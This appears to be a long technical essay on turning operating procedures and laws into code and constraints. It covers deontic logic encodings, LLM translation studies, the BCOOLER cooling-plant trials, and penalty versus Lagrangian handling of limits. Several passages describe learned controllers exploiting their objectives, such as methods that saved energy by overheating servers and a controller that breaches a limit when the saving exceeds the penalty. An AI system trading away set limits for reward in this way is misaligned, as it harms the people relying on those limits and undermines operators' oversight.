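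The cross-reference is easier to handle if somebody follows it. Suppose entry 4.7 forbids storm mode while the river is above the outfall. A programmer who encodes only 4.3 produces a controller that uses storm mode even when the river is that high. Statutes also layer exceptions over general rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a provision applies as it stood on a given date, and that a later amendment can change that version retrospectively. The source label on an encoded rule therefore needs a date as well as an edition.

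Entry 4.3 also assumes that all three pumps work. With one pump out for repair, letting the well fill to 3.4 metres might leave too little reserve. The manual's author had no reason to write this down, because operators could see the dismantled pump.

The meaning of "when conditions allow" depends entirely on what operators know. *Use Automation To Reduce Operator Stress, Increase Plant Safety*, an article in the trade publication Chemical Processing, describes plants where the written procedures are out of date, so workers rely on personal experience more than the company intended. It adds that refineries have traditionally treated starting up some units as a craft that depends on knowing the particular plant and its quirks. Because the document doesn't contain this knowledge, an encoder has to get it from the operators, a task known as elicitation.

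### Stages from text to tested code

People who encode legislation usually split the text into short passages first. They then name the facts on which the rules depend, write each passage as one or more if–then rules, attach the exceptions, and run the result on test cases. In the method of Olivieri, Palmirani and Buriola (2025), encoders start with a fragment of text and produce a set of rules and scenarios for checking them. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) presents a method that turns a traffic rule into a diagram of behaviour and then into a timed automaton, a model with states and clocks that software can analyse. Such a diagram is useful in a plant because an operator who can't read logic can still point out a wrong arrow.

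Both Witt's and Olivieri's teams write the rules in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the language has symbols for obligation [O], permission [P] and prohibition [F]. "Defeasible" means that one rule can override another. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, give the general form as

r: a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ c

where r is the rule's name, the a's are its conditions and c is its conclusion. Entries 4.3 and 4.7 become

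r₁: wet ⇒ [O] storm
r₂: riverHigh ⇒ [F] storm
r₂ > r₁

On a wet day with a low river, only r₁ applies, so storm mode is obligatory. If the river is also high, the two rules have opposite conclusions, and the last line gives r₂ priority. In the temporal logic used for the inlet well, the engineer would have to rewrite the formula as G ((*wet* and not *riverHigh*) ↔ *storm*), and rewrite it again for every further exception. With the priority line, the code keeps the manual's layout, which makes it easier to compare the two when someone revises 4.7.

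The work is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day and risks burnout. At that rate, a 200-page operating manual would take one person 40 to 50 working days. Governments have still used the method. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the customer service department of New South Wales translated the state's Community Gaming Regulation into code in 2020, and the state's consumer regulator built a compliance tool on that code.

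### Manual, prompted and automated procedures

How much of a procedure needs encoding depends on how much of it people still carry out. The article in Chemical Processing distinguishes three arrangements. In a manual procedure, operators work from the SOP or from memory. In a prompted procedure, the control system presents the steps and waits for the operator to acknowledge each one before continuing. In an automated procedure, the system runs the whole sequence and stops only if an operator or the system itself intervenes.

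For the rule "open the discharge valve and confirm it before starting the pump", a prompted version needs little more than the order of the steps, because the operator decides whether the valve is open. An automated version needs the position switch, the 30-second wait and the alarm. One procedure can combine prompted and automated steps, so the works could automate the valve and leave the return from storm mode as a prompt. A prompt is sensible for a step whose condition nobody has managed to write down, although the electronic record will then show only that somebody pressed a button.

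Two sets of documents from the International Society of Automation cover this kind of work. ISA-88 describes how to build procedures out of modules for batch plants, which make a product one quantity at a time, as food and drug manufacturers do. ISA-106 is its counterpart for continuous plants such as refineries. An engineer could write and test a module such as "open a valve and confirm it" once, then use it in forty procedures. The article reports that batch plants had used ISA-88 for years, while prompted and automated procedures were not yet well established in continuous plants. Where continuous plants had automated a sequence, they had often used poorly documented custom code. Repeated changes could make that code almost impossible to translate, which would leave it no easier to check against the SOP than an operator's memory.

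The article compares automation to having the best operator on duty all the time. The comparison holds only if the code captures what that operator knows.

### One speed limit and 52 programs

In 2013 Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment on a rule with hardly any vague words, the speed limit. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, 52 programmers working separately each wrote a program to count speeding violations during an hour-long commute and issue mock tickets. The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They received speeds from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer and a second file with the speed limits. The researchers told one group to implement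 "the letter of the law". Another group was briefed on a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed, and worked from it.

For the same drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Suppose, for example, that the car reports its speed once a second and exceeds the limit for ten minutes in total, spread over five stretches of road. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets, one that treats each stretch as an offence issues five, and one that allows speeds up to ten miles an hour over the limit may issue none.

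Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) attributes the variation to such assumptions, including whether to punish all speeding or to follow the law's intent and tolerate small excesses. On hills, the car exceeded the limit even with the cruise control set to it, which was an argument for tolerance. After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself.

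The range from none to one per reading combines groups that had different instructions, so it does not measure how much people given the same instructions differ. It also shows how much the choice of unit matters, and the same choice arises in a plant. Penalising a controller for each minute above 3.0 metres favours short breaches, but if the penalty applies once per breach, one breach of six hours scores better than two of five minutes.

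Two years later, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that legislators write many laws on the unspoken assumption that police officers will be lenient, whereas the designers of an automated system must decide in advance when to allow leniency. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The paper also recommends keeping some human inefficiency in law enforcement to protect civil liberties, a concern that has little bearing on a pump. The point about leniency still applies, since a plant manager who wrote "never above 3.0 metres" may have ignored readings of 3.02 for twenty years. The encoder should ask whether to include that tolerance rather than decide alone. According to Robohub, the experiment's results suggest that someone with rule-making authority needs to settle such details.

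### Three coders and a copyright act

Witt and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with three research assistants who had legal training, unlike the programmers in the speed-limit experiment, and had already worked together on encoding. Over two weeks in late 2020, each assistant spent up to 7.5 hours a week translating parts of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic.

In the first week, they encoded four exceptions to copyright infringement, for research, criticism, parody and news reporting, without contacting one another. Their encodings were on average 4.27 percent similar. At the start of the second week, they met online for two hours and agreed on the key terms, which the language calls atoms. They then separately encoded three other sections, on the nature of copyright, the works it covers and what infringes it. Average similarity rose to 57.64 percent.

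Witt and colleagues credit the increase to their combination of manual and automated checks for validating code. But the sections differed between the weeks, the coders had another week of practice, and no comparison group worked without the meeting, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of agreeing on terms. Part of the increase may also be superficial, because the meeting removed differences in naming by design. If one coder writes "fairDealing" and another "dealingIsFair", comparing their code shows a difference even if both understood the law in the same way.

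Some of the remaining disagreements were about the law itself. The coders struggled with vague words and grammatically ambiguous sentences. They also had to decide whether lists of examples were complete, and how sections that overlapped with each other or with other statutes fitted together. Witt and colleagues resolve many of these difficulties by consulting definitions and court decisions, a step they call legal alignment. They accept that some questions can't be answered until the facts are known.

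Even if the three coders had agreed perfectly, their code could still have been wrong, because they could all have made the same mistake. Witt and colleagues give the example of Australia's "robodebt" system, which automatically matched data to find people the government had supposedly overpaid in welfare. Legal errors in the code led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of false debts, and it settled a class action for more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

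### Traffic rules and recorded driving

Another way to check an encoding is to run it on records of what people actually did. Traffic research is well suited to this because the rules are public and researchers have recordings of real traffic. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) wrote a set of rules for dual carriageways in temporal logic and evaluated them on a public dataset. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger, Mayer and Althoff, 2020) draws on German law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and covers topics such as following distance and overtaking, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025).

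A safe following distance shows why a count of violations is hard to interpret. One natural definition is that the driver behind can stop in time if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. If both cars travel at speed v, the gap has to be at least

v·t + v²/(2b) − v²/(2f)

where t is the reaction time of the driver behind, b is how hard that driver brakes and f is how hard the car in front brakes. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), with a reaction time of half a second and equal braking, the minimum gap is 15 metres. With a reaction time of one second, and braking of 6 metres per second squared behind and 8 in front, it is almost 49 metres. A driver 25 metres behind the next car obeys the first encoding and violates the second, and both are defensible translations of "keep a safe distance".

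Suppose the stricter version classed 40 percent of ordinary drivers as offenders. Many of them might really be breaking the law, or the formula might be stricter than a court would be. It might also lack an exception for drivers who need a few seconds to restore the gap after another car cuts in. The percentage alone can't distinguish these explanations, so someone has to look at the flagged cases. A rate near zero is also inconclusive, because a formula that is far too lax would produce one too.

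A plant can run the same check on its own logs. If the encoded rule for storm mode disagrees with what the operators did in 90 hours of last year, the engineer can ask the rule's owner about each of those hours. Some of the disagreements will turn out to be errors in the code and others mistakes by the operators.

Later work on traffic has moved from single rules to combinations of rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* proposes running the models of several rules in parallel to find pairs that may conflict. The 2025 survey reports that in real driving a vehicle often cannot satisfy all the rules at once, and describes methods that relax the less important ones.

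### Language models as encoders

If a coder manages five pages a day, it makes sense to try having a language model write the first draft. Horner and colleagues tested this on the complaint-handling sections of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, comparing eight models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 first cut the text into short passages. The models then translated each passage into defeasible deontic logic, guided by step-by-step instructions and, in the final version of the prompt, three worked examples. The researchers also tested a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o and a pair of models in which one named the atoms and the other wrote the rules.

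They checked the output with six questions. The first concerns the passage as a whole and asks whether the rules cover all of it. The other five concern each rule separately:

- Is it syntactically valid?
- Does its meaning match the text?
- Are obligations, permissions and prohibitions in the right places?
- Are the conditions right?
- Do the atoms have clear and consistent names?

A rule that fails one question automatically fails all later ones. A passage's score is the average share of the five questions that its rules pass, and an incomplete translation halves that score.

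One passage in effect forbids a supplier from closing a complaint unless the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with one of three other clauses. One output contained four permissions, one for each of these conditions, but no general prohibition. This translation scores 0.5 if the four rules pass every other question. But in a system that allows whatever no rule forbids, it restricts nothing, so the supplier could close every complaint on arrival. Horner and colleagues also define a stricter score that counts only perfect translations, which is more useful for choosing a model to encode a plant's SOPs.

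Other errors were less conspicuous. An early prompt produced a rule that required the supplier to close a complaint once the consumer consented, although the text only allowed it. Sometimes a model joined conditions with "and" where the text had "or". A common fault was a rule with too many, too few or wrong conditions. In one case, the prohibition applied only if the consumer had not consented and the supplier had complied with none of the three clauses. Horner and colleagues object that the extra conditions are unnecessary because the permissions already cover those cases. In a plant, the extra conditions could also do harm, because this logic normally requires a negative condition to be established as a fact. If a sensor fails and the fact is unknown, the prohibition with the extra conditions does not apply. Without them, it applies unless a permission defeats it.

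The models also gave different outputs for the same input, even with randomness set as low as the settings allowed. A second run may produce different rules, so a company that uses a model this way should save one output, review it and put that version under management of change.

Horner and colleagues report "promising alignment" between the models' translations and those of experts. They tested only three subsections of one code, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. None of the six questions specifically addresses timing, sequence or units, where a translation of a startup procedure is most likely to go wrong.

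*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes several later studies that replaced human grading with a comparison of results. Yadamsuren and colleagues graded a program made from US tax provisions against tax returns prepared by other people. Vernie and Grabmair had language models formalise provisions of EU law, then used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to find inputs for which the translations give different results. The paper's own project compares encoded rules with independent records, such as insurers' decisions, and applies the law as it stood on the date of each case. These methods test what the code does, so a coder's choice between names such as "fairDealing" and "dealingIsFair" doesn't affect the result.

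A company could also skip encoding the rule and let a model apply the written text directly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading models fail in a characteristic way when a text contains exceptions to exceptions. The paper's system translates the chain of exceptions into formal constraints, which a solver then evaluates.

### Cases from the rule's owner

Checking the code against records works only where the records are right, and a plant's logs include its operators' mistakes. The best reference for an SOP is the person with authority over the rule. That person may not be able to read the code but can decide concrete cases, and should do so before seeing the program's results.

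Suppose the owner of entry 4.3 has now defined wet weather as an inflow above 0.20 cubic metres per second. Some cases for the works might then look like this. In the first two, the pump has already started at 14:05, 14:15, 14:25, 14:35, 14:45 and 14:55.

| Case | Owner's answer | Error that the case would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Request for another start at 15:04 | Refuse | Counting starts by the clock hour |
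| Request for another start at 15:05 | Allow | Counting over 61 minutes instead of 60 |
| Inflow 0.21, no rain, river low | Storm mode | Using the rain gauge to define wet weather |
| Inflow exactly 0.20, river low | Normal mode | "At least 0.20" in place of "above 0.20" |
| Inflow 0.21, river above the outfall | Normal mode | Leaving out the exception in 4.7 |
| Controller has commanded the valve to open, switch still shows it shut, pump start requested | Refuse | Trusting the command instead of the switch |

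Most of these cases are just to one side of a boundary. A case with an inflow of 0.60 in pouring rain would pass under nearly any encoding, so it tests very little. Only a program that counts over the correct hour handles both the 15:04 and 15:05 requests correctly.

The owner will not think of every boundary case, but Vernie and Grabmair's technique can supply more. Two people or two different models encode the entry separately, and a solver looks for a situation in which the encodings disagree. The owner decides the correct outcome, and that decision becomes another test case. The method can't detect a misreading that both encoders share, which is more likely if both encodings come from the same model. Whenever anyone changes the manual or the code, the owner should check whether the old answers still hold, and the engineers should then rerun the whole collection of test cases.

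## A field case: constraints for a learning controller in two cooling plants

People who own a rule can often judge a concrete case long before they can state the rule. Engineers who put a learning controller into two working cooling plants found this with nearly every rule they needed. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. All the authors worked for the AI laboratory DeepMind, for Google or for Trane, which supplies building management systems. They adapted a controller that Google had used in its own data centres and called the result BCOOLER.

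### The plants and their old controller

A plant of this kind sends cold water through a building in a loop of pipes, and the water takes up heat. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move that heat into a second loop, which carries it to cooling towers outdoors. The chillers, pumps and fans all use electricity, and reducing the use of one can increase the use of another. For example, running the towers harder takes more power, but it sends colder water back to the chillers, which then need less. The best number of chillers depends on the load. In mild weather, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of 200 tons (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat), but less at 800 tons.

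Before the trials, each plant was run by a "sequence of operations", a program of hand-written rules that starts and stops equipment and picks the setpoints, the target values that simple local controllers then hold. Engineers write it from experience and basic physics, so it is in effect an SOP that a machine carries out. The engineers included only commands they considered acceptable, so the facility managers had never had a reason to list forbidden ones. A controller that searches for the most efficient command needs such a list.

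### Eighty-three constraints

Luo and colleagues drew up the list with Trane and the managers, and it had 59 action constraints and 24 state constraints. An action constraint could be as simple as "the setpoint of this chiller is at most 42°F", and BCOOLER always had to respect all 59. A simple state constraint might require a certain water temperature to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) throughout the controller's planning horizon.

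Others were much harder to write. One had the form

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

Here t₁ is a temperature, and the other symbols are either sensor readings or values that the manager had chosen and might change. The formula sets a limit that varies between two endpoints. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature and the manager has set l₂ = 60, l₁ = 50, h₂ = 80, h₁ = 44 and h₃ = 52. The limit on t₁ is then 52 degrees when it is 50 outdoors, 50 when it is 70, and 47 when it is 90. A manager would probably describe this rule as "the hotter the day, the colder the water, within reason", which someone then has to turn into five numbers.

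The 24 state constraints fit neither of the usual encodings, soft or hard. The managers could tolerate small breaches, which suggests a soft constraint, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get them to assign a penalty to a breach. The controller could not guarantee a hard constraint because the readings also depended on the weather and the number of people in the building. The engineers settled on a filter that removes any command predicted to break a limit.

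### Choosing a command every five minutes

BCOOLER's reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. At one site, each command consisted of seven continuous settings, such as water temperatures and flow, and five counts, such as how many pumps to run. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there were about seven million combinations. The program built combinations one setting at a time and discarded a partial combination as soon as it broke an action constraint, which left about 100,000 candidates. Most were close to the previous command, with a few further away in case the plant needed a larger change.

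Ten neural networks then assessed every candidate. Each network received 50 sensor readings and the 12 settings, and made 25 predictions, one for energy use and one for each state constraint. For a limit of the "at most" kind, it predicted the highest reading over the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same structure, but they started from different random weights and saw the training data in a different order, so they disagreed most where data was scarce. BCOOLER took the mean of the ten predictions, added one standard deviation, and removed the candidate if the sum passed the limit. With invented predictions and a limit of 45°F, the filter works like this:

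| Mean predicted high (°F) | Standard deviation | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44.6 | 0.6 | 45.2 | Removed |
| 44.2 | 0.5 | 44.7 | Stays |
| 44.9 | 0.05 | 44.95 | Stays |
| 43.5 | 1.8 | 45.3 | Removed |

The last candidate has the lowest prediction of the four, but the networks' estimates for it differ too much. The third can go almost up to the limit because its estimates are close together.

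From the remaining candidates, BCOOLER usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding one standard deviation. If one candidate has a prediction of 300 kilowatts with a deviation of 5 and another 297 with a deviation of 12, their scores are 305 and 309, so the program chooses the first. In 5 percent of decisions, about 14 a day, the program explored. It subtracted the deviation instead, which changes the scores to 295 and 285 and makes the second candidate better, and then picked at random from the candidates that had passed the filter, favouring those with better scores. The building management system ran its own safety checks on the chosen command and could change it before it reached the equipment. The engineers retrained the networks on the newest data every day, so the policy changed daily.

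Luo and colleagues state that this procedure respects the state constraints if the prediction model is correct. Even well-trained networks may not meet that condition, because they learn by minimising squared error and so predict the *average* peak for a situation. The actual peak will often be higher. The standard deviation doesn't account for this, since it measures how much the networks' predictions differ, not how much the weather varies. With plenty of data, all ten could predict 44.9 for a command that leads to 45.3 on every third afternoon.

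Deciding how many chillers to run required looking more than 15 minutes ahead. To prevent wear, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before stopping one, the controller had to predict whether the others could carry the load for that long. The engineers wrote rules for this decision by hand instead of leaving it to the networks. They also left the order in which the chillers took turns to the old system, because the constraints on balancing their running hours extended over weeks.

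### Constraints that left nothing to choose

At times during the trials, BCOOLER produced no command because its constraints had ruled out every candidate. This can easily happen. For example, one manager might require a flow of at least 1,500 gallons a minute for each running chiller, while another limits total flow to 2,500 when only one cooling tower is available. With two chillers running and one tower available, the flow would have to be at least 3,000 and at most 2,500. Both rules are sensible, and the conflict is visible only when they are read together.

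The sequence of operations was the fallback controller. It took over automatically when BCOOLER had no feasible command or broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, and people on either side could also switch BCOOLER off by hand. After a manual switch-off, Trane had to turn it on again. The fallback kept the buildings cool, but it had never had to meet the new list of constraints. The engineers then looked for the conflicting rules and asked the managers which of them were necessary.

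The engineers found a second kind of error when they compared the two controllers' decisions. Several times, the old controller had done something that the list forbade and that BCOOLER would have done if allowed. The readings similarly showed periods when both controllers broke a limit because it was too tight. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax these limits.

This was probably right in most cases, since the managers had been content with the old controller's behaviour for years. But the method only finds rules that are stricter than past practice. A missing rule shows up only when the new controller does something the old one never did. The search also favoured saving energy, because it started from commands that BCOOLER, which was rewarded only for saving energy, would have issued without the constraints. An engineer who repeats the exercise should ask the rule's owner about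 commands that only the new controller has issued, as well as those it was denied.

### Old data that was too uniform

The team had no accurate simulator, so BCOOLER had to learn from the plants' own records. Less than a year of data was available from the old controller, an expert program, and much of it was useless. The old controller had kept many settings the same throughout, so the data contained almost no evidence of what other settings would do. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load, without using the commands. Their average error was still low because the commands in the data hardly varied.

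A network whose predictions don't depend on the command can't enforce a state constraint either. It predicts the same temperature for all 100,000 candidates, so the filter removes all of them or none.

The engineers caught the fault with tests built on expert knowledge. They took a recorded situation with a chiller setpoint of 42°F, moved the setpoint half a degree up or down, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change that specialists and past data led them to expect. Checks on a few dozen such relationships became the main test for releasing a new model. Giving each group of predictions only the inputs that mattered to it helped, but the networks still did not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team finally discarded the old controller's data and trained only on BCOOLER's, although there was only about a tenth as much of it.

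The useful data therefore had to come from experiments on occupied buildings. The plants recorded about 300 samples a day, and the managers expected BCOOLER to match the old controller within a few weeks. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper with several of the same authors, adds that engineers have to negotiate the amount of exploration with the facility's staff, who usually want less. Constraints make data even scarcer, because a controller never collects data on commands that its filter removes. BCOOLER therefore has no direct way to discover that its filter has wrongly removed a good command.

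### A setpoint of 47 under a limit of 45

At one point, BCOOLER set a chiller to 47°F to make the supply water as warm as the rules allowed, which was 45°F. The limit applied to a master sensor in the shared supply pipe, but the chiller followed its own internal sensor, which read 2°F higher. A setpoint of 45°F would therefore have produced water at 43°F by the master sensor, 2°F colder than necessary. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements that BCOOLER discovered.

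The rule "keep the supply water at 45 or below" can naturally be encoded as a constraint on states or on actions, and whether BCOOLER kept it depends on which is used. It was encoded as a state constraint on the master sensor, which BCOOLER satisfied exactly. If the managers had written it as an action constraint, "no chiller setpoint above 45", a setpoint of 47 would have violated it, and the filter would have removed that setpoint.

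The managers presumably cared about the water's actual temperature, which no one could determine from two sensors that disagreed. If the chiller's sensor was reading too high, the water was at 45, as everyone wanted. But if the master sensor was reading too low, the water was at 47, and the building was getting warmer water than its managers had approved while the records showed full compliance. Someone would have had to check both sensors against a third thermometer to find out.

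Repairing a sensor could also cause a breach. Luo and colleagues show a case in which a calibration made the chiller sensors' readings jump. After such a correction, a setpoint of 47 would produce 47 in the supply pipe, but networks trained on the old offset could still predict 45 and let the command through until new data had corrected them. Plants with such a controller should treat sensor calibration as a change to the controller and tell its engineers beforehand.

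### Savings and violations

To compare the two controllers, the team alternated them daily for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on each day of the week once every two weeks. The team left out the first two hours after each handover so that the effects of one controller would not be attributed to the other. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and load, and compared the controllers only within each group.

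BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the commercial complex. The trials were well designed, and weather alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large over three months, but the cause is less clear. Savings grew during the trial at one site, and Luo and colleagues give three possible reasons: more data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads, when the equipment had spare capacity. The trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, so savings might be lower over a full year with a hot summer.

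Engineers had also retuned the old controller while preparing the plants for the trial. Luo and colleagues conclude that BCOOLER would probably save more against an average plant. That is plausible, but some of the extra saving would come from the retuning, which requires no machine learning. Likewise, if the fault behind the sensor that read 2°F too high was in the chiller, recalibrating the sensor would have saved energy under the old controller too.

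The published comparison of how often the constraints were met covers one of the two sites. BCOOLER met the state constraints there most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. This supports the claim that occupants were no worse off than before, but not the claim that the filter prevented breaches. The fallback shortened any serious breach by taking over, so the rates describe BCOOLER and its fallback together.

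The team did not test the components separately, because running two versions side by side for long enough was not feasible during the trials. So nobody knows how many breaches the margin of one standard deviation prevented, or whether a margin of two would have been better. The trials also covered only two plants, and Chervonyi and colleagues warn that a policy trained at one facility may not work at another, even a similar one.

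### Later deployments

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented successor, which controlled the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The researchers had the same problem with narrow historical data. Instead of exploring on the live system, they built the room's layout and a symmetry from physics into the model, and trained the policy entirely on past records. They included temperature limits as penalties in the reward and had no filter like BCOOLER's. The operator at first let them control only 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them.

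They observed no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours and report energy savings of 14 to 21 percent. The absence of violations is impressive for a method that only penalises breaches, although two other learning methods saved energy on the team's small test rig by overheating the servers. The savings estimates are based on weaker comparisons than BCOOLER's. The 21 percent figure compares 24 hours in November with parts of two days in May, and the longest test ran the two controllers one after the other, for a fortnight each.

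A more recent trial went badly. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory. As with BCOOLER, a rule-based program took over when a temperature left its permitted range, but here the learned controller resumed automatically once the temperature was back in range. The controller was trained in a simulator calibrated on the real plant. In 90 simulated days, it supplied heat at a lower cost than the old rules and held the supply temperature slightly better, with an average shortfall of 0.9°C against 1.1°C. In three days on the real network, its average shortfall was 3.5°C, against 1.1°C for the old rules, and the heat cost slightly more. Three days with different starting conditions are a small sample, but a gap this wide is a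 reason not to approve a controller on simulated compliance alone.

Learned controllers elsewhere have had mixed results in meeting constraints. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), the learned controller ran the chillers below their minimum load more often than the rule-based one did, for short periods when little cooling was needed. Meta has avoided learning on live equipment altogether. Its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that a policy learned online could breach service requirements or even make temperatures unsafe.

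Such trials remain rare. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on field tests of advanced heating and cooling control, only 11 of which tested reinforcement learning in commercial buildings. They judge that 71 percent of the field tests used methods that may give unreliable estimates. They recommend comparing a controller with measurements from the same building, ideally for a month or longer. BCOOLER's trials meet both standards. In the commercial tests they consider reliable, which include tests of model predictive control (planning ahead with an explicit model of the building), costs fell by 13 percent on average, weighted by test length. Neither reinforcement learning nor model predictive control has been widely adopted.

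Only 13 of the 104 papers report the cost of installing and maintaining the controller or discuss the difficulties of doing so. Luo and colleagues describe the work on the constraints as time-consuming but do not say how long it took. A plant manager can therefore estimate the electricity that a controller like BCOOLER might save, but not the hours that staff and engineers would spend writing and correcting its 83 rules.

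## Where the constraint acts: in the reward, in a filter, in the procedure itself or in separate equipment

BCOOLER removed forbidden commands before choosing among the rest, while the controller in the two Chinese server rooms relied only on penalties in its reward to stay within the temperature limits. Engineers can also keep the written procedure and let the controller adjust only the numbers in it, or install separate equipment that overrides the controller. They can use any of these four arrangements for the same limit, but each depends on different conditions for the limit to hold. A plant manager should find out what those conditions are before asking about savings.

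### A penalty is a price

The water level in the inlet well at the wastewater works has an upper limit of 3.0 metres. Suppose the designers subtract 5 dollars from the controller's reward for every minute above it. Electricity is expensive in the early evening, and the controller can save 4 dollars a minute by postponing the pumping. It keeps the water below the limit because the penalty is larger than the saving. Then the tariff triples on a cold evening in January, which raises the saving to 12 dollars a minute. The controller lets the water rise past the limit and gains 7 dollars for each minute it stays there.

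A penalty of 1,000 dollars would prevent this but create another problem. The controller can't predict the inflow exactly, so it multiplies the penalty by the chance of a breach. If postponing the pumping for a minute carries a 1 percent chance of one minute above the limit, the expected penalty is 10 dollars, and the controller pumps at the expensive rate. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected penalty is 1 dollar, and it waits. The penalty therefore sets an acceptable level of risk that changes with the price of electricity, although the manual mentions neither risk nor price.

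Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for a requirement that nobody may trade away. In one of their examples, no penalty gives the right answer. Applied to a plant, it could describe a machine with a single setting x between 0 and π/2, which uses cos x units of energy and emits sin x units of pollution. The task is to use as little energy as possible while emitting at most 0.6. The correct setting emits exactly 0.6 and uses 0.8 units of energy. With a penalty weight c, the machine instead minimises

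cos x + c · sin x

| Setting | Energy | Emissions | Total with c = 0.9 | Total with c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanest | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.34 | 1.46 |
| Dirtiest | 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

Raising the weight from 0.9 to 1.1 moves the lowest total from the dirtiest setting to the cleanest, and the two tie at exactly 1. No weight gives the correct setting the lowest total.

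This happens because both curves are concave (shaped like an upside-down bowl). If they are convex (shaped like a bowl), a suitable weight exists, but the designers still have to find it. Ramirez and colleagues describe training a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. Finding an acceptable penalty weight took seven complete training runs, whereas a method that works with the constraint directly can meet the requirement in one.

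They also point out that a penalty makes changes to the requirement harder to notice. An engineer who raises the limit in the well from 3.0 to 3.2 metres has visibly changed a rule, and the plant's management-of-change process should catch it. If the engineer instead lowers the penalty from 5 dollars to 4, the effect on the well may be the same, but the change looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties as a way to handle preferences. The recommendation that the chlorine pump "should" change speed by at most 5 percent a minute is a good candidate for a penalty, since the plant already allows departures from it.

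### A penalty that rises while the rule is broken

In the Lagrangian method, the designers state the allowance d and let the training program find the penalty weight, written λ and called the multiplier. The policy is trained to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost. After each round of training, the program measures the cost C and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

The step size η determines how fast the weight λ changes. Suppose the allowance is 2 hours above the limit per simulated month, η is 0.5, and λ starts at 0. In the first round, the well is too high for 10 hours, so λ rises to 4. In the second, it is too high for 5 hours, and λ rises to 5.5. In the third, it is too high for only 1 hour, and λ falls to 5.0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a "learned price of constraint violation". A fixed penalty is the case in which η is 0.

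Ramirez and colleagues compared a fixed penalty weight with an adjustable one on a classification task that required an average probability of 70 percent for one class. They tried 20 values for the fixed weight and the same 20 for the step size used to adjust the other. None of the fixed weights brought the average within a percentage point of 70, but 15 of the step sizes did. The classifier with the adjustable weight reached 84 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good fixed weight too, so the comparison is about ease of tuning.

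The weight λ also shrinks once the policy complies, which causes the method's best-known fault. Eventually the reward dominates and pulls the policy back over the limit, and *SGPC* (2026) describes the resulting swings around that limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that λ reacts late, so training alternates between breaches and excessive caution. An engineer who stopped training at an arbitrary round could get a policy that breaches the limit or one that is too cautious.

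Thermostats can swing in the same way. The basic update adds up past errors, as the integral term of an industrial controller does. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed adding terms for the present error and its rate of change, which damps the swings. Ramirez and colleagues found that an update of this type recovered the correct setting in the cosine example at every limit they tested, although the basic update does not converge there. The added terms have settings that someone has to tune.

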